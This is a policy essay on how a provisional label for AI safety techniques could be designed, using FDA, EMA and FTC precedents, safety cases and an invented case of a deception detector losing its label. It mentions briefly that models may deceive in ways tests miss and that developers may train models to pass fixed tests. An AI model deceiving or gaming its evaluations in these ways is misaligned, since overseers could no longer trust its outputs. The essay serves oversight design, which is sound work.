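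### What the law could do about a misused label

US law already bans deceptive advertising. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It could easily act against a company that invented a label or kept advertising one after losing it.

A true but misleading claim is harder to deal with. A developer might advertise a labelled filter without mentioning that it has loosened the filter's settings. The FTC could argue that the omission is deceptive, but it would need to show how consumers understood the advertisement. Experiments like the ones on the word "breakthrough" could provide that evidence.

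In its Green Guides, the FTC warns that an environmental seal that doesn't explain its basis will probably make people think the product is good for the environment in general, a claim companies can rarely back up. The guides aren't binding and don't cover AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a badge with only the words "AI safety breakthrough".

Enforcement is slow, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. The awarding body could protect itself better by registering the label as a certification mark, a type of trade mark that shows a product has met someone else's standard. It could then sue a company that used the label without permission. It would have to control how companies use the label, because an owner that fails to do so can lose the mark. The owner also can't apply the mark to products it sells, so an AI company couldn't own a label for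 its own techniques.

Neither law would do much to prevent riskier releases, because a developer that describes its labelled technique accurately and then uses it to justify releasing a more dangerous model hasn't deceived anyone.

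## How could a provisional label be designed to avoid these faults?

An awarding body could prevent many of these faults by writing better rules for the label, and it could draw on more than the breakthrough designation. The FDA also assesses methods that companies use across many drugs, such as ways of measuring liver damage or carrying genes into cells. AI safety techniques are more like these methods than like a single drug, because developers can build one technique into many models.

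### How the FDA assesses methods

| Programme | What the FDA assesses | Evidence needed | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development tool qualification | A tool for testing drugs, for a stated purpose | A full package of evidence, after two earlier submissions | The FDA can change or rescind it |
| Platform technology designation | A technology in one approved drug that could be used in others | Preliminary evidence that reuse would not harm quality, manufacturing or safety | The FDA can revoke it, with written reasons |
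| Advanced manufacturing technologies designation | A new way of making drugs, for a stated purpose | Data showing a substantial improvement, with drug quality at least as good | The law creating it has no clause on revocation |

#### Qualified tools

A drug development tool may be a biological measurement, a questionnaire about symptoms or an animal model of a disease. The FDA qualifies each tool for a "context of use", meaning the purpose and conditions that the evidence supports. Under the U.S. Code, an applicant submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence, and the FDA can stop the process at each step. Once the agency has qualified a tool, anyone may use it in that context.

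Qualification is voluntary. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*, companies can use an unqualified tool, but FDA staff will then review it as part of each drug application. Applicants can also return with new data and ask for a wider context of use.

In 2025 regulators in Europe and the US qualified an AI system in this way. The system, AIM-NASH, scores images of liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes scarring. Pathologists often disagree about these images. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set tight limits on the tool's use in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). A pathologist has to accept or reject each score, and the images must come from one named scanner model.

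The developer set the criteria for success in advance, then compared AIM-NASH with individual pathologists, using an expert panel's verdict as the correct answer. The tool did about as well as the pathologists on two features of the disease and better on the two that they find hardest to agree on. The qualification covers only the "locked" version, and a major change may require requalifying the tool. The EMA has no procedure yet for updating a qualification, so drug companies must document even minor changes when they apply for approval.

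A label for AI safety techniques could copy most of this, but it would have to work much faster. The EMA issued its final opinion 20 months after the developer's submission, and tools in the US often take longer. Friends of Cancer Research's *Data-Driven Insights* found that applicants seeking to qualify a biological measurement took a median of 31 months to develop a plan. The FDA then took 14 months to review it, twice its target.

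By July 2026 the FDA had qualified 22 tools and had 160 in development, according to *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026). The special route it opened in 2020 for novel tools had 27 projects and had not yet qualified any. Qualified tools don't always get much use. In October 2024 the Digital Medicine Society counted seven qualified measures of patients' symptoms and functioning, only three of which had helped regulators assess a new medicine.

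The FDA's qualification process is slow partly because it requires much stronger evidence than a provisional label would. Some specialists want an intermediate status. Pink Sheet's *Tiered Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports that a working group has suggested "formal tiered recognition" for biological measurements, a change that may need new legislation. A provisional AI label could be the lower tier of a similar system.

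#### Platforms and manufacturing methods

Many gene therapies use a modified virus, called a vector, to carry a gene into a patient's cells. One vector can carry different genes, so the platform designation helps companies reuse what they and the FDA have already learned about that vector. The FDA has 90 days to decide on a request. Under the U.S. Code's *Platform technologies* section, the designation doesn't lower the standard for approving any drug.

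The first designation went to Sarepta Therapeutics on 2 June 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta LGMD trials all hit by FDA hold*. The FDA revoked it 46 days later. Three patients had died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving gene therapies that used the same type of vector. The FDA said publicly that the evidence no longer showed Sarepta's technology could be used in several drugs without making them less safe.

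This was far quicker than the Tonix case, which took more than a year. It also shows that a fault in one product can count against a method wherever companies use it. But deaths are unusually strong grounds for acting fast. The decision to revoke an AI label would more often depend on a disappointing test score, which the developer could dispute more easily. BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway's future is uncertain* (2025) added that the revocation supported earlier doubts about whether the FDA should have granted the designation.

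At least two more companies, Krystal Biotech and Precigen (2026), have since received a platform designation. Companies don't always need one, though, because under the FDA's draft guidance a sponsor whose technology is ineligible can still use knowledge from its earlier applications.

The manufacturing programme is also small. The FDA's *Advanced Manufacturing Technologies Designation Program* reports that by October 2025 the agency had received 18 requests, granted three and was still reviewing nine. It refused requests for reasons that included missing data, unsupported claims of improvement and failure to show that the method suited a particular context of use. The FDA met its 180-day deadline each time, but no company had yet submitted a drug application that used a designated method. The FDA can't consider new requests after 1 October 2032.

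### Europe's PRIME scheme and a reform of accelerated approval

Since 2016, the EMA has run PRIME (short for "priority medicines"), its counterpart to the breakthrough designation. PRIME gives developers early advice and closer contact with regulators if their drug may offer a major advantage over existing treatments. The EMA accepts roughly a quarter of applications and can remove a drug that stops meeting the criteria. Unlike the FDA, it publishes a list of the drugs it has accepted.

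The European name should mislead people less than "breakthrough" does, because "priority" describes what the regulator will do rather than the drug. Its acronym could still mislead, since "prime" also means first-rate. Finding out whether patients read less into the European name would require experiments like the one on "breakthrough".

The US also improved how it follows up early evidence when it reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, in the same law that created the platform and manufacturing designations. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Sponsors must report on their progress about every six months. The FDA can also withdraw an approval through a shorter procedure, without the formal hearing that sponsors could previously demand.

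Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows why the old procedure needed changing. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, and in 2019 a larger trial found no benefit. In 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing it, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Olaratumab's withdrawal went faster, partly because its confirmatory trial was already under way when the FDA approved it.

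The equivalent rule for an AI label would be to grant it only after someone has agreed to run the confirmatory test, has the money for it and can get access to the models. This would delay some labels and exclude researchers who can't find a tester. One objection is that a label is supposed to help attract money and access. The body granting labels could address this by paying for the tests itself, but it could then label fewer techniques.

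### What should the label be called?

The label's name should describe what will happen to the technique without praising it, as "under test" does. "Promising" would be unsuitable because it raised readers' opinion of a cancer drug almost as much as "breakthrough" did.

Even a dull name may not be enough, because any status that an expert body grants selectively will improve people's opinion of whatever receives it. After Krystal received its platform designation, analysts at the investment bank William Blair told clients they saw it as "validating" the company's technology, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Second Platform Designation Goes to Krystal After Sarepta Withdrawal*. They had a point, because the FDA had examined the technology and chosen it.

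A dull name such as "under test" would also do little to help a start-up attract investors, and one purpose of the label is to draw money and talent into safety research. But the body awarding the label can offer developers advice, computing power and access to models whatever the label is called. It could also test several names on a few hundred people before choosing one, which would cost very little.

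### What should it cover?

Every label should state its context of use: the harm the technique addresses, the version of the technique, the models it was tested on and how people are meant to use the results. For example, "picks out possibly deceptive answers for a person to check, on these three models" lets a developer judge whether the evidence applies to its own product, while "detects deception" is too vague.

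Naming the models also deals with the problem that techniques may stop working when models change. The drawback is paperwork, since a technique with three uses, tested on models from five developers, could need 15 separate entries. Narrow entries may also be little help to someone whose model isn't listed. The FDA's approach to tools is a reasonable compromise, because applicants can start with a narrow context and widen it as they collect evidence.

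The body should forbid anyone from applying the label to a whole model or company, or advertising how many labels a company holds. Otherwise customers may take a label on one filter as a promise about the chatbot. A customer who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe needs a test of the chatbot itself. The best objection is that because customers buy chatbots rather than filters, the rule keeps potentially useful information from them, but that information is easy to misread without the technical details.

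The rule would be hard to enforce completely. A body that owns the label as a certification mark can control who displays the badge, but it probably can't stop a company from truthfully saying that its chatbot contains a labelled technique. The rule would also make the label less valuable to developers, so fewer would apply.

### What should the tests compare, and who fixes the pass mark?

Applicants should state what their technique will be compared with. Testers would run the same model with the technique, without it, and with the best simple alternative. This would stop developers from crediting a safety technique with a new model's general improvement. Such comparisons would also have exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders much earlier.

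A head-to-head comparison can be unfair to a new method that complements the existing one, though. Suppose an existing monitor catches 80% of deceptive answers and a new one catches only 60%. If the new monitor catches half of the answers that the old one misses, using both catches 90%. The new monitor would do worse in a head-to-head comparison, even though adding it halves the number of missed answers. Applicants should therefore be able to claim either that a technique is better than the comparator or that using both is better than using the comparator alone.

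The body should also publish a pass mark for the confirmatory test before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer whose technique fails can look for another measure on which it succeeded, as drug sponsors sometimes do. The body should limit repeat attempts and publish each one. If a useless technique has a 5% chance of passing, three independent attempts give it a 14% chance of passing at least once.

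A fixed test can become outdated, and developers may train their models to pass it. The body could fix the measure, the pass mark and the method of writing questions, but keep the questions secret. If researchers discover halfway through that the measure is bad, the body should be able to change it, provided that it publishes the change and the reason before seeing any results.

Pass marks are also arbitrary near the boundary. With a pass mark of 75%, a technique that scores 76% keeps its label and one that scores 74% loses it, though the difference may be due to chance. Publishing the scores with the decision would help readers see how close a technique was to the pass mark.

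### When should it expire?

Suppose half of labelled techniques work when they receive the label, and each working technique has an 80% chance of still working with each new generation of models. After one generation 40% will work, and after two only 32%. So the label should expire after a fixed period, or soon after the next generation appears if that comes first, unless the technique passes a re-test. The developer would then have to show that the label is still justified, whereas the FDA has to make the case for rescinding a designation.

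Re-testing could be a lot of work. If 30 techniques have labels, each label covers models from five developers, and each developer releases two generations a year, the body will have to run 300 re-tests a year. It can automate many of them, but tests by skilled attackers take people and time.

An expiry date can also remove the label from a good technique because nobody paid for the re-test. University researchers would suffer most, and a developer might switch off a useful safeguard because its label had expired. The body should therefore distinguish between "expired without a re-test" and "failed a re-test". The technique would still lose its label, but people wouldn't assume that it had failed.

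### What should the public see?

A public register should list every label granted, refused or lost, with reasons. The FDA can't do this for breakthrough drugs or devices. Its *Breakthrough Devices Program* had granted 1,320 designations by the end of June 2026, but the agency generally can't disclose them before a device reaches the market unless the company has made the information public. The FDA is much more open in its tool programme, where it posts its decisions and information from submissions at each stage.

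Publishing refusals is the hardest part to defend, because it could put researchers off applying with early ideas and may damage a technique whose only problem was a small study. The FDA often refuses requests because of poor trial design, which doesn't mean the drug is bad. But if the register leaves out refusals, nobody can tell whether the body rejects most applicants or almost none, and a developer can hide repeated failures. The register could say "not enough evidence yet" when that was the reason for a refusal.

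Some details would have to stay secret because they could help attackers. The register can record that a filter failed, and on which models, without publishing the wording that got past it.

### How would a label fit into a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain what could go wrong, what it has done about each danger and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

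Suppose an AI developer wants to let a chatbot answer customers' questions about insurance without supervision. Part of its safety case might claim that the chatbot will rarely deceive a customer without staff finding out. That claim could depend on four premises:

- A detector catches nearly all deceptive answers from this model.
- The detector checks every answer.
- Staff review the flagged answers in time to correct them.
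- The model has not learned to deceive people in ways that the tests missed.

A labelled detector gives some support to the first premise and none to the other three. If the label means that the detector has a 50% chance of working, and each of the other premises has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is

$$0.5 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.43$$

If the detector then passes a confirmatory test and its chance of working rises to 95%, the total rises to about 81%. That may still be too low, so the developer might add a second safeguard that works even if the detector fails. Writing out the premises makes it harder to treat one label as proof that the whole system is safe.

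Safety cases also have a weakness, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had treated it largely as a paperwork exercise. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the safety case for an AI model, including whether the label covers that model.

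### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A small company has built Detector D, which reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that may be deceptive. The company applies for a label covering three models from different developers, A4, B4 and C4. The comparator is a second chatbot that reads each answer and judges whether it is deceptive. The testers set both methods to flag 1% of honest answers.

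In early tests, Detector D catches 82% of deceptive answers and the second chatbot catches 60%. In March 2027 the body grants Detector D a label for choosing which answers a person should check. The body rules out automatic use because of false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers Detector D will correctly flag 820 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one flag in 13 will be right.

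The body also publishes the terms of the confirmatory test. An independent team will write new scenarios, on which Detector D must catch at least 75% of deceptive answers and beat the second chatbot by at least ten points. The label will expire after a year or three months after the developers replace their models, whichever comes first.

In August all three developers release new models, A5, B5 and C5. The independent team trains Detector D on them using the company's instructions and runs the test in October. Detector D catches only 48% of deceptive answers, while the second chatbot, which now also uses a newer model, catches 71%.

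The team also repeats the test on the old models. Detector D still catches 79%, but the newer chatbot catches 77%, so the lead has shrunk from 22 points to two. The label is no longer justified even for the models it was granted on. The company replies that a different training method would raise the detector's score on the new models to 70%. The body invites it to apply again with that version, and withdraws the label in November. Any developer that relied on Detector D in a safety case now has to revise that case.

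The register entry has four lines:

- **Use:** Detector D, version 1, for choosing possibly deceptive answers for a person to check, on models A4, B4 and C4 only.
- **Early result, March 2027:** caught 82% of staged deceptive answers, against 60% for a second chatbot. Nobody knows how well it works outside staged tests.
- **Confirmatory test, October 2027:** caught 48% on models A5, B5 and C5, against 71% for a second chatbot. The pass mark was 75%.
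- **Status:** label granted 1 March 2027 and lost 9 November 2027.

The label lasted about eight months. Under rules like those for the FDA's breakthrough designation, the company might have kept it until the body had gathered evidence, given notice and heard the company's reply.

### Would it be better to publish the results without a label?

A body could publish the first three lines of that entry and leave out the fourth. It would run the same tests against the same comparators but wouldn't grant or withdraw a label. Developers would have no label to advertise, and a technique that scored 74% would look almost the same as one that scored 76%, as it should. The body would also avoid disputes over revocation.

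Developers now largely publish their own results, and they can choose which tests to run, which to report and when to stop testing. A register that includes every test, with the method published beforehand, would remove much of that freedom. It would need some way to make developers take part, such as a condition on research grants or government contracts.

People can still read too much into bare facts, as many did in the experiment on the word "breakthrough", so publishing only the results would probably reduce the exaggeration without removing it.

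The label's main advantage is that people don't have to interpret test results themselves. A school choosing software can't easily judge whether 82% against 60% is good, or whether a result from March still matters in November. If labels expire, the school can settle the second question by checking whether the label is still valid. The label also gives developers a reason to submit to a demanding test that they might fail.

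But the developers who build techniques into models need the results most, and they can read a table of test scores. A small research group can also get most of what would help it without a public label.

A body could start with the register and add a label later if too few developers took part. Dropping a label after introducing it would be harder, because companies that already had it would resist.
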